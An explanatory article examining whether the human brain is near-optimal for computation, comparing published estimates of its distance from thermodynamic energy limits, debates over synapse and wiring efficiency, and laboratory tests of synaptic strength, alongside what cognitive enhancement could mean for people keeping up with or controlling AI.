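# Is the human brain near-optimal for computation, and could enhancement let people keep up with AI?

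## What "near-optimal" and "keeping up" mean

The human brain fills about 1,400 cubic centimetres and runs on roughly 20 watts. Until recently, nothing else could hold a conversation or prove a theorem. Computers can now do both. Neuroscientists and computer scientists have long asked how close the evolved brain comes to the best possible computer, and recent progress in computing has made that question more important. It also raises the practical question of whether people could improve enough to matter if artificial intelligence (AI) keeps improving. Proposed ways to enhance people include brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both), drugs, genetic selection, and software that reproduces a whole brain.

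Neither question can be answered until someone specifies the measure and constraints for "near-optimal" and what people would be "keeping up" at. For example, published estimates of the brain's energy efficiency vary greatly. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that, on the simplest physical view, a neuron's computation handles a hundred million times fewer bits per joule than the best possible. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, a modelling study by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, puts the whole brain at 79% of its physical limit. Much of that gap comes from what each pair of researchers counts as handling a bit.

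### The brain in numbers

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes how they work. Branches called dendrites receive signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. At the far end it reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The expected size of that change is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, so a synapse can store information as well as pass it on.

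Textbooks usually give the number of neurons as 86 billion. The figure comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, which found a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that this small sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the true average. A second group applied the same technique to the brains of five elderly women and found a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the usual figure and stresses how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. The dispute doesn't affect arguments about computing power, because they mostly depend on differences of a factor of ten or more.

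Synapses are far more numerous. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, based on counts in five young men. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion, along with 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres of insulated nerve fibre in young people. The density figures in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) imply roughly twice as many synapses, so the estimates support little more precision than "on the order of 10^14".

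*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* estimates that the brain runs on 15 to 25 watts, and according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, it uses 20% of the body's energy while making up 2% of its weight. This energy demand keeps most neurons quiet most of the time. Lennie estimated how often they can fire from the cortex's glucose supply, which yields about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules a minute of ATP, the compound that powers cells. Cell maintenance and resting voltages use most of that, leaving about 3.9 × 10^20 for the ion movements that spikes cause. Each spike uses about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules for those movements. Across 19 billion cortical neurons, that allows an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 if every doubtful assumption is set to favor more spikes. Neurons in a monkey performing a task can briefly fire 100 times a second, but very few can be this active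 at once. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the energy supply can support one in only one of every 312 cortical neurons at a time.

Quanta Magazine gives a higher average, 4 spikes a second. Part of the difference may come from sampling, because electrodes most easily find the spontaneously active cells, as Lennie points out. At either rate, the brain is slow by electronic standards. Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the upper firing rate at about 1,000 spikes a second and the fastest axon signals at about 100 metres a second, both about a million times slower than their equivalents in a computer chip.

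### Six measures of efficiency

Carlsmith notes that computational power has several dimensions even in ordinary computers: how many operations a machine performs, how much it stores, and how fast it can retrieve what it stores. Machines that learn have more. The list below follows *Brain Efficiency*, which sets the last item aside as more a matter of culture than anatomy.

| Measure | What to count |
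|---|---|
| Energy | Operations per joule |
| Volume | Operations, or stored bits, per cubic millimetre |
| Speed | Delay before a task is finished |
| Circuit | Number of parts, and of successive steps, that a basic task needs |
| Data | Experience needed to reach a given level of skill |
| Learned methods | How well the acquired procedures suit the task |

A designer can often improve one of these by making another worse. For instance, faster switching uses more energy, and a larger memory takes up more volume and needs longer wires. A single score for "efficiency" hides these trade-offs.

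It also hides large differences between tasks. A person can recognise a face in well under a second. A neuron needs about 10 milliseconds to gather a few spikes and pass a signal on, so visual recognition has time for only a dozen to a hundred successive steps, which is few for such a hard problem. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit products and a long addition, which might take the same person ten minutes with a pencil. An ordinary processor finishes in a few billionths of a second. At 20 watts, the brain uses 12,000 joules in ten minutes. Concentration raises the brain's energy use by about 5% above rest, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, as reported by Quanta Magazine. That extra energy alone comes to about 600 joules, still vastly more than the processor uses.

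The brain is better at recognising faces than at long multiplication, even though both tasks run on the same neurons at the same power. Natural selection worked on vision for millions of years but never on long multiplication. Even *Brain Efficiency*, which argues that the brain is highly efficient, concedes a strong case that it multiplies large numbers inefficiently. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* describes the roboticist Hans Moravec's more general point that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, and the reverse. The choice of task can therefore determine whether the brain looks near-optimal, even before anyone measures its energy use.

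### Constrained, local and global optima

Suppose someone has settled on a measure and a task, and let *f*(*x*) be the score of a design *x*. A global optimum is a design that no other physically possible design outscores. A constrained optimum is the best design available given fixed conditions, such as living cells, body temperature and about 20 watts. A local optimum is a design that no small change improves, though a very different design might be better. If *P* is the set of all physically possible designs and *C* the smaller set that meets the conditions, then

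$$\max_{x \in C} f(x) \le \max_{x \in P} f(x)$$

because every design in *C* also belongs to *P*. Lifting a constraint can raise the best attainable score or leave it where it was; it cannot lower it. How far the score rises is a question for experiment and engineering.

One example of a claim about *C* is Hofman's (2014) argument in *Evolution of the human brain* that human evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. He argues that a brain's processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present volume. If he is right, growing a primate brain beyond that size would add no processing capacity, but his argument doesn't cover silicon computers.

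Local optima matter because evolution works through small inherited changes, each of which must leave the animal able to survive. A lineage can therefore stay at a design that no small change would improve, even when a very different design would be better. *Beyond scaling* describes several ways animals deal with the same problem, which is that the resources needed for long-distance wiring grow faster than the brain itself. Rodents have small brains, primates have a smaller fraction of neurons with long connections as their brains get larger, and bird brains are organized differently altogether. Each solution may be the best that small changes could reach from that lineage's starting point, but it's unlikely that all of them are the best possible design.

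The choice of *f* matters as much as the choice of constraints, because a brain that is optimal for survival on 20 watts may not be optimal for general computation. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, who has reviewed the evidence on energy-saving in neural signalling, told Quanta Magazine that brains evolved to maximise information per unit of ATP, which differs from maximising information. A neuron could in theory fire up to 500 times a second and would convey the most information at about 250. The rate that conveys the most information per unit of energy is under 10, close to the average of 4 that he cites.

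A simplified calculation shows where such numbers come from. Divide time into slots of two milliseconds, each with room for one spike or none, and let *p* be the chance of a spike in any slot. If the slots are independent and free of noise, each one carries

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This quantity peaks at *p* = 1/2, when a spike is as likely as silence: 250 spikes and 500 bits a second. At 4 spikes a second *p* is 0.008, and the neuron conveys about 34 bits a second. It has given up some 93% of the information and saved more than 98% of the spikes. Each remaining spike carries about 8 bits where it would have carried 2, because a rare event tells the receiver more than a common one. Real neurons are noisy and their spikes are not independent, so the true amounts are smaller, but the shape of the trade is the same. Total silence would be no bargain either, since a neuron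 that never fires still has to maintain its resting voltage.

For an animal that may go hungry, this is a good trade. Quanta Magazine estimates that the extra 5% of energy the brain uses for hard thinking would add up over 20 days to a full day of the brain's energy. An engineer with mains power and a deadline might well choose the other end of the curve. The brain also has to manage the body, and Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, thinks this takes most of its energy. If he is right, comparing the brain's 20 watts with a processor's power draw counts energy used for work the processor never does.

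### Three senses of keeping up

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's mental performance above what it would otherwise be. When its advocates say it could help people keep up with AI, they may mean any of three things.

The most modest meaning of "keeping up" is that people would stay useful in joint work with AI. A person meets this standard if working with an AI system produces more value than the system does alone, after subtracting the cost of the person's time. Someone much less capable than the system can meet it, for instance by knowing a client's circumstances or catching an occasional bad error. Even a very able person can fall short if their corrections mostly make the output worse.

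Matching AI's performance is a much harder standard. The enhanced person has to equal the AI system on the same task, without using it, and at a comparable speed and price. AI systems also keep improving, so a treatment that gives a fixed gain meets the standard only until they pass the new level. The rate at which enhancements improve therefore matters as much as the size of any one of them.

Control is a separate matter. It means that people can set the aims of AI systems, notice when a system departs from them, and correct it or shut it down. This does not strictly require equal ability, since a company's board can dismiss an engineer whose work none of its members could do. Equal ability is also not enough, because a person who equals one AI system still cannot read everything that ten thousand copies of it produce. Control depends on institutions, legal powers and physical access to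 machines as well as intelligence. Elon Musk presents brain implants as a way for people to join with AI and not be left behind by it, but a faster link to a computer might make someone more useful without giving them any more authority over AI.

### How the two questions connect

If the brain falls far short of the physical limits on some measure, engineers have room to build machines that do the same work with less energy, space or time. This doesn't mean that brains themselves can be improved, since living cells might be unable to form any of the better designs. If instead the brain sits at a constrained optimum, biology may be unable to improve it much on that measure, but a machine free of the constraint could still surpass it. For example, a data centre can draw megawatts, and it doesn't have to pass through a birth canal or grow from a single cell. Carlsmith adds that the most efficient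 way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way.

The proposed enhancements differ in which constraints they would lift. A stimulant alters the chemistry of an existing brain but leaves its size and layout alone. Embryo selection chooses among combinations of genetic variants that the parents already carry, all of which are close to the present design. An implant changes how information enters or leaves the brain. Whole brain emulation would remove the need for living cells and their energy budget by using software that reproduces a particular brain's processing closely enough to behave as that brain would. Evidence that the brain is a local optimum would therefore weaken the case for stimulants and embryo selection much more than the case for emulation.

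Even there it would have limited weight, because natural selection favored brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and people now may want something else from them. Suppose a change in brain chemistry improved concentration but raised the body's need for food by a tenth. That could have killed a forager in a lean season, while an office worker might only need to eat a little more.

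## Calculations from physics: how far the brain is from energy limits

Energy is the one constraint on the brain for which physics gives an exact minimum. The minimum applies to erasing information, which brains and present-day chips do constantly. Several people have compared this minimum with the brain's 20 watts to estimate how much energy the brain wastes. Their answers range from roughly ten to a hundred billion times the minimum, even though they mostly agree about what neurons physically do.

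### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer published the limit in 1961. Consider a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. A system with *W* equally likely states has an entropy of *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so the cell's entropy is *k* ln 2. Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least *k* ln 2. Adding entropy Δ*S* to surroundings at temperature *T* takes heat equal to *T*Δ*S*. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least

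$$Q_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing it into the brain's power gives the most erasures the brain could perform:

$$\frac{20\ \text{W}}{2.97\times10^{-21}\ \text{J}} \approx 7\times10^{21}\ \text{per second}$$

*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives the limit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which yields 1.6 × 10^22 operations a second. Both figures match the results of using the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. The difference is a factor of 2.3, too small to affect arguments about orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

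Carlsmith asked two physicists whether this calculation is sound. Jess Riedel of NTT Research was very convinced that the brain can't exceed about 10^22 erasures a second, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). He expected the true number to be much lower, because most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, produces entropy without computing anything. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute accepted the figure as a first back-of-the-envelope bound but said a rigorous version would take a large research project, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). Landauer's formula assumes a bit with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, whereas the brain constantly takes in new inputs, runs many computations at once, and has bits that are correlated.

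### How little energy the brain might need

The calculation so far gives an upper limit on the brain's computation. Sandberg also estimated a lower limit, based on how much information a network of neurons loses as it runs. Some small differences in the network's starting state can grow until its later state is unpredictable, while others disappear, so the starting state can't be recovered. In 2010, Monteforte and Wolf simulated a network of simple model neurons and found that it lost about one bit per neuron for each spike.

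If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses 10^11 bits a second. This would take about 3 × 10^-10 watts at the Landauer limit, or 1.3 × 10^-10 watts with Sandberg's printed value. The brain uses 20 watts, so by this estimate it is about 11 orders of magnitude above the limit.

Sandberg calls this a very weak bound because it counts each spike as a single yes-or-no decision and ignores the thousands of synapses that contributed to it. Another calculation in the same paper puts the brain much closer to the limit. Sandberg divides the maximum number of erasures among all the brain's synapses, assuming 8,000 synapses per neuron. With the corrected limit, each synapse gets about 8 million erasures a second. A standard detailed simulation of the ion currents in one small piece of a neuron takes 1.2 million arithmetic operations a second. If each operation erased several bits,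 the simulation would be close to the limit, and Sandberg concludes that synapses are fairly efficient.

That comparison counts the computation needed to imitate a synapse in detail, which could be far more than the synapse's useful work requires. Sandberg's estimate for the detailed simulation comes from Eugene Izhikevich, who also has a simpler neuron model that needs 13 operations where the detailed one needs 1,200. If the simpler model captures everything that matters, the estimate of the synapse's efficiency falls by a factor of about 90.

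### Cannell's argument that the brain is close to the limit

Jacob Cannell tries to avoid this problem in *Brain Efficiency* by adding up the minimum cost of each physical part. He starts with reliability. A bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or random heat will flip it. For a barrier of energy *E*, the chance of an error is roughly

$$p \approx e^{-E/kT}$$

Physicists usually express these energies in electronvolts (eV). One eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 0.02 eV, and a barrier that low leaves the bit almost random. At 0.1 eV the bit fails about once or twice in a hundred tries. At 1 eV the formula gives an error rate near 10^-17. Cannell gives 10^-25, which by this formula would require about 1.5 eV. The discrepancy doesn't affect his main point that reliable computing takes about 50 times the Landauer limit if a machine throws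 away the whole barrier energy each time it erases a bit.

Cannell next estimates the energy needed to send bits along wires. He divides a wire into segments about one nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron at these energies, and assumes that a bit uses one barrier energy for each segment it crosses. This comes to about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre, which is about what real wires on chips use. He assumes that each of the brain's fibres carries an average of 10 bits a second and concludes that the brain's wiring needs at least 1 watt, or about 0.1 watts if it tolerates more errors.

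The 1 watt figure implies a total length of 10^9 metres, but Hofman gives over 10^8 metres. If the true length is close to Hofman's figure, the minimum for reliable signalling falls to 0.1 watts. Spikes use about 13% of the brain's energy, according to figures from Lennie that Sandberg cites, or 2.6 watts out of 20. That would be about 26 times the minimum, compared with less than 3 times using Cannell's length. The conclusion that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit therefore depends on which length is right.

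The last major cost is at the synapses. A synapse scales an incoming signal by its weight, which amounts to a multiplication. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses do this to 8 bits, meaning they can distinguish 256 levels. They represent each level by a number of charged particles, and each particle crosses the membrane or fails to cross partly by chance. With *N* particles the random variation is around √*N*, so distinguishing 2^*b* levels takes about

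$$N \approx 2^{2b}$$

particles. For 8 bits this is 65,536, which Cannell rounds up to about 100,000. At 0.1 eV each they cost 6,000 to 10,000 eV, or about 10^-15 joules. He estimates that the brain's synapses handle 10^14 signals a second and perform up to ten multiplications for each, so their minimum is between 0.1 and 1 watt.

Cannell notes that 100,000 is also close to published estimates of how many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane during a typical transmission. This shows that a synapse uses about as many ions as an 8-bit analog multiplication would need, but not that it achieves 8-bit precision. The measurements he cites, from a brain region called the hippocampus, put average precision at about 5 bits, which would take only about 1,000 particles. He answers that precise synapses need so many more particles that they account for most of the total even if they are a minority.

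Wiring and synapses together then need about 1 or 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts Cannell allows for the brain's computing. He concludes that the brain is probably at the limit for its size, or "within an OOM or so" (order of magnitude) of it. He also thinks it is within a few orders of magnitude of what a machine of any size could achieve.

### The argument for a much larger gap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell rounds this to six orders of magnitude and disputes it. Yudkowsky argues that when a spike travels, thousands of ions cross each stretch of membrane, and the cell then has to pump them all back. Each of these steps is irreversible and requires its own minimum amount of energy, while a single photon in an optical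 fibre could carry the same message.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell by the pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil, first disputes the factor of 50 for reliability. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a suitable machine could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, losing only about *kT* ln 2.

DaemonicSigil also sees no reason to multiply with analog quantities. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing 16 bits at 0.02 eV each takes 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog multiplication. The 0.32 eV figure is a minimum for an ideal machine. An ordinary digital multiplier uses many logic gates and discards information at most of them, so it would need far more energy even if each gate were perfectly efficient.

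Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit from one place to another, which is what wiring does. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops.

Cannell answered in the comments that he had meant conventional irreversible machines all along, which include every brain and nearly every computer anyone has built. In such machines, the barrier energy does turn into heat. He accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. His argument therefore doesn't establish a thermodynamic limit, which would hold for any machine that anyone could ever build, and it leaves open how much better an unconventional machine could be.

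### What counts as a synapse's work

The two sides can use the same figure for a synapse's energy use and still differ by five orders of magnitude on how far it is from the physical limit. Sandberg reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that one synaptic transmission uses about 10^-14 joules. The table shows this figure divided by the minimum energy for each of several tasks that the synapse might be performing.

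| Task that one transmission performs | Minimum energy (joules) | Synapse's energy as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, ideal machine | 3 × 10^-21 | 3 million |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally, ideal machine | 5 × 10^-20 | 200,000 |
| Erasing one bit reliably, conventional machine | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 60,000 |
| 5-bit analog multiplication, on Cannell's assumptions | 1.6 × 10^-17 | 600 |
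| 8-bit analog multiplication, on Cannell's assumptions | 10^-15 | 10 |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls between the first two rows, and Cannell's estimate is the last row. Most of the difference between them comes from Cannell's choices to count a transmission as a precise multiplication and to require that it be analog. Levy and Calvert's factor of a hundred million also depends on how they define a neuron's useful work.

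Yudkowsky objected to both choices, asking why a synapse would need 8-bit precision and why using tens of thousands of particles to represent one number shouldn't count as poor design. Cannell defends the precision on the grounds that artificial neural networks need roughly 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well, and that a synapse has to store and update its weight as well as multiply by it. He defends analog design because it packs memory and arithmetic into one tiny device. These are reasonable arguments that the synapse is a good design for a cell to build, but they don't show that thinking requires 10^14 precise multiplications a second.

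The same disagreement appears over computer chips. Cannell estimates that a 2021 graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, used a few hundred electrons per switch and was one or two orders of magnitude from its practical limit. Wolpert puts silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude from Landauer's bound. Engineers know how these chips work, so the estimates must differ largely because Cannell and Wolpert compare the chips with different minimums.

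Riedel and Wolpert both think the brain is far from Landauer's limit. Riedel points to the nerves that tell a leg to kick, which use far more energy than the message's few bits require. He also mentions living systems that use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. But cells can process information quite efficiently in some circumstances. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Wolpert had recently co-written a paper finding that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit. He expects neurons to do much worse than ribosomes but says he doesn't know, and he thinks scientists understand too little about how the brain computes to even state the problem precisely. Both physicists were giving informed judgements, without a measurement of the whole brain's efficiency.

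### Whether future machines could avoid the extra costs

DaemonicSigil tried to show in a later post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, that reliable erasure doesn't have to take 1 eV. The post models the bit as a particle in one of two wells. A machine lowers the wall between the wells, then raises the floor of one of them. If it raises the floor slowly enough, the particle almost always moves to the other well before the machine has used much energy lifting it. The machine then restores the wall. In this model, the chance of success approaches certainty while the average energy used stays near *kT*.

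The energy needed for reliability can also be shared among many bits. Suppose a machine resets 100 bits together, by giving every pattern except all zeros an extra energy *E*. If the bits settle into equilibrium, the chance that they all end up as zeros is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+(2^{100}-1)e^{-E/kT}}$$

If *E* is 100*kT* ln 2 + 50*kT*, the chance of failure is about *e*^-50. The total is about 119*kT*, or 1.2*kT* per bit. A separate margin of 50*kT* for each bit would take more than 40 times as much energy.

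Cannell objected that the model leaves out the energy needed to raise and lower the walls. Michael Frank, a reversible computing researcher whom both sides had cited, partly supported each side in the comments. He said his figure of about 1 eV was for conventional designs that discard the signal's energy, and that more complicated methods could in theory get closer to *kT* ln 2. But he added that these methods generally take more time, and that most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the control mechanism, which can be substantial.

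A formal result in *Refining Landauer's Stack* (Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) also supports Cannell. It applies to erasure under control signals that look the same run forwards or backwards, as the signals in modern digital computers do. Under that condition, a machine must release more heat to make fewer errors, and reliable erasure takes far more energy than Landauer's limit. DaemonicSigil's slow method avoids this requirement because its steps happen in a particular order. So the extra energy Cannell says reliability requires seems to be real for the way people build computers now, but it isn't a law for all computers.

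His minimum for wiring has held up less well. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes attributes the losses in chip wires to a voltage mismatch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a bit down the wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so using nearly a thousand times more voltage than necessary wastes nearly a million times more energy. Byrnes describes several possible remedies, including tiny voltage converters and switches that work by physical contact. He thinks they are consistent with physics but very hard to manufacture, and he doesn't expect them soon.

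A participant in a 2023 prize contest on Cannell's claims found a counterexample in ordinary coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* calculates that a 100-metre cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second while losing about 0.9 watts as heat, or roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's minimum for low-reliability wires is 10 femtojoules, about 200 times as much. Cannell replied that such cables are enormously thick and that his limit was for wires a few nanometres wide. The organiser, who described himself as a layman and had once given a talk on Cannell's views, decided that the model of wires as rows of tiny segments "seems likely invalid".

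The brain's own wiring is also evidence against Cannell's minimum energy for reliable signalling. *Brain Efficiency* cites an estimate by Ralph Merkle that a spike uses 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel one millimetre along an insulated axon. That is 5 × 10^-21 joules per nanometre, about a twentieth of Cannell's minimum. If neurons already use less energy than this minimum, it can't be a lower limit on what wires require.

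Reversible computing could in principle avoid most erasures. Charles Bennett began working out how in 1973, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*. The machine keeps enough information to undo each step. After computing the answer, it copies the answer out, then runs backwards to return its memory to the starting state. Riedel says this adds only modest overhead for large computations, with one method taking two or three times as long at worst.

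Wolpert is skeptical, arguing that reusing the machine requires erasing both the old input and everything it stored along the way, which wipes out the savings. Riedel answers that most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate steps than for the input and final output, so a machine that cleans up those steps by running backwards still avoids most of the energy loss. This seems logically right, but nobody has built a large reversible computer that competes with ordinary ones. Riedel adds that there is little point in trying while chips lose thousands of *kT* per operation for other reasons.

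### Size, cooling and speed

Cannell also argues that the brain's size and slowness follow from its energy limits. Counting only synapses and wires, he estimates that the brain is at most 100 times wider than it strictly needs to be, and more likely 10 times. He thinks a smaller brain would have trouble getting rid of its heat.

To show this, he spreads 10 watts over 0.01 square metres and gets 1,000 watts per square metre, about as intense as sunlight at the Earth's surface. A body that could lose this heat only by radiating it would settle close to the boiling point of water. But 0.01 square metres, a square ten centimetres on each side, is much too small for the surface of a brain. Even a smooth sphere with the volume of a 1,200 cm³ brain has a surface of about 0.055 square metres. For that area and the full 20 watts, the same formula gives a temperature of about 10°C.

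Radiation is a poor guide to the brain's cooling because blood carries away most of the heat. Sandberg considers this cooling fairly limited, since the blood arrives at body temperature and only 750 to 1,000 millilitres flow through the brain each minute. But the brain's 20 watts of heat would warm that much blood by only 0.3 to 0.4°C.

Whether a smaller brain would overheat is harder to settle. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's reply pointed out that, on Cannell's assumptions, a brain half as wide would have wires half as long and so would produce about half the heat. Heat would also have half as far to travel to the surface, so the temperature might not change. Cannell replied that how much heat a coolant can remove depends on surface area, which would fall to a quarter. Neither tested this on a working device. A machine's designer could also use a much colder coolant, which an animal can't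 do because it has to keep its cells at 37°C.

Cannell's argument about speed is stronger. He calculates that electronic circuits running at the brain's low voltages could switch millions of times a second, so low voltage alone doesn't explain why the brain is so slow. He attributes the slowness to power use, which rises in proportion to speed. If a brain-like machine needs 10 watts at 1,000 steps a second, it needs 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion.

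With only 10 watts of power, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for an animal that learns throughout its life. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits of compressed sensory information over a lifetime, and that 2 × 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each can store about the same amount. The match is suggestive, though the brain has no obvious need to keep everything it senses. GPUs have the opposite design. Cannell estimated in 2022 that one GPU had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and they would have enough processing power to run 1,000 copies.

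### Machines can use more power

These trade-offs all depend on a fixed power supply, which a data centre doesn't have. One megawatt would power 50,000 brains, so a machine 1,000 times less efficient than the brain could still do 50 brains' worth of computing with it. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each of those 50 would cost $2 an hour. In the speed calculation, a brain-like machine that ran 1,000 times faster than a person would need 10 kilowatts, which no animal could supply but is ordinary for a computer room.

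Energy would limit machine intelligence only if computers were enormously less efficient than brains. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that they were. He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, roughly the power consumption of all humanity, and that closing the gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg worked backwards from this figure and found that it assumed about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. He points out that such a calculation can produce any energy requirement, depending on the number of operations assumed.

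Cannell uses the brain's efficiency to predict how quickly AI could improve. If brains were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, the first AI system to match a person might soon find ways to make its hardware vastly more efficient. If brains are already close to the limit, there is less to gain that way, and he expects slower progress. His critics replied that an AI developer could build more chips. Cannell agreed but said this would take time and money, since manufacturers can't quickly multiply their output. He doesn't claim that the brain's efficiency caps machine intelligence. He expected that a brain-sized AI system might need about a kilowatt with the hardware of the time, and that the world could power billions of them.

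Better procedures can also save energy on the same hardware. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. Much of the difference comes from how each represents the items. A person has to perceive and compare them through slow, general-purpose mental steps, while a computer stores them compactly and operates on them directly. If more human thinking can be done this directly, a machine might need far fewer operations than the brain uses, and the minimum energy per operation would be a poor guide to the total energy needed.

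## Laboratory tests: whether neurons and wiring sit at an optimum

Laboratory researchers can test whether a synapse, a nerve fibre or the layout of a nervous system is a constrained optimum, meaning the best design that living cells could produce rather than the best that physics allows. They pick one feature, such as the strength of a synapse, and an objective, such as bits delivered per joule. They then calculate or measure how the objective changes as the feature varies, and compare the feature's best value with its actual value in the animal.

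In many of these tests the objective is a ratio. If *x* is the feature, *I*(*x*) the information it delivers and *E*(*x*) the energy it uses, the score is

$$\eta(x) = \frac{I(x)}{E(x)}$$

The score peaks where a 1% increase in *x* raises information and energy use by the same percentage. Increasing *x* lowers the energy used per bit up to that point and raises it beyond. Whether an animal sits at the peak therefore depends partly on what the researcher counts in *I* and *E*.

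### Making synapses stronger and weaker

When a spike arrives at an excitatory synapse, channels in the receiving cell open and sodium ions flow in. The synapse's conductance measures how easily the ions pass. A higher conductance makes the current larger and the receiving cell more likely to fire, but the cell must then pump out more sodium, using one ATP molecule for every three ions.

Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015), in *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, measured both sides of this trade-off in slices of rat brain. They studied the connection between the eye and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays visual signals to the cortex. In four-week-old rats, one fibre from the retina forms a single giant synapse on one relay cell, which makes it easy to compare the cell's input with its output. The team cut away the cortex, blocked inhibitory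 inputs, and stimulated the fibre with spike trains that retinal cells produce in response to natural films.

The fibre carried about 19 spikes a second, and the relay cell fired about 4. Of the incoming spikes, 19% set off an outgoing one, 55% changed the cell's voltage without making it fire, and 26% had no detectable effect. To measure information, the researchers played each of five spike trains five times. The more a cell's responses vary, the more information they can carry, but variation between repeats of the same train is noise, so the researchers subtracted it from the total to get the information transmitted. The input carried 94 bits a second and the output 18.3, although each outgoing spike carried about as much information (4.7 bits) as each incoming one (4.9).

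The researchers then replaced the real synapse with an artificial one. A computer read the cell's voltage, calculated how much current a synapse of a chosen strength would let in at that moment, and injected that current into the cell body. At normal strength, the cell fired about as often as it had with its real input. At higher strengths, it transmitted up to four times as much information, with the maximum at about 12 times the normal conductance. At that maximum, it transmitted less than half as many bits per ATP molecule as it did at normal strength.

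Bits per ATP peaked at the normal conductance in six of the ten cells, between half and three times normal in three more, and at nine times normal in the last. The fitted peaks averaged 0.90 of the normal conductance, with a standard error of 0.10. When the team included the energy used by outgoing spikes, the average fell to 0.75, with a standard error of 0.13. Harris and colleagues report that neither average differs significantly from 1. With only ten cells, though, the 95% confidence interval for the second average is roughly 0.46 to 1.04, so a synapse of half the normal strength might be the most efficient. The experiment places the synapse within about a factor of two of the optimum.

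Neither energy total includes the energy the cell uses to stay alive and hold its resting voltage. This energy, *F*, doesn't depend on the synapse's strength, but counting it would move the optimum upwards, because the score would become *I*/(*E* + *F*). At the old peak, 1% more conductance adds about 1% to both the information *I* and the energy *E*. If *F* is as large as *E*, the total energy rises by only about half a percent, so a stronger synapse would score better. Leaving *F* out is reasonable because the cell uses that energy anyway, but an engineer deciding how many neurons to build would count it.

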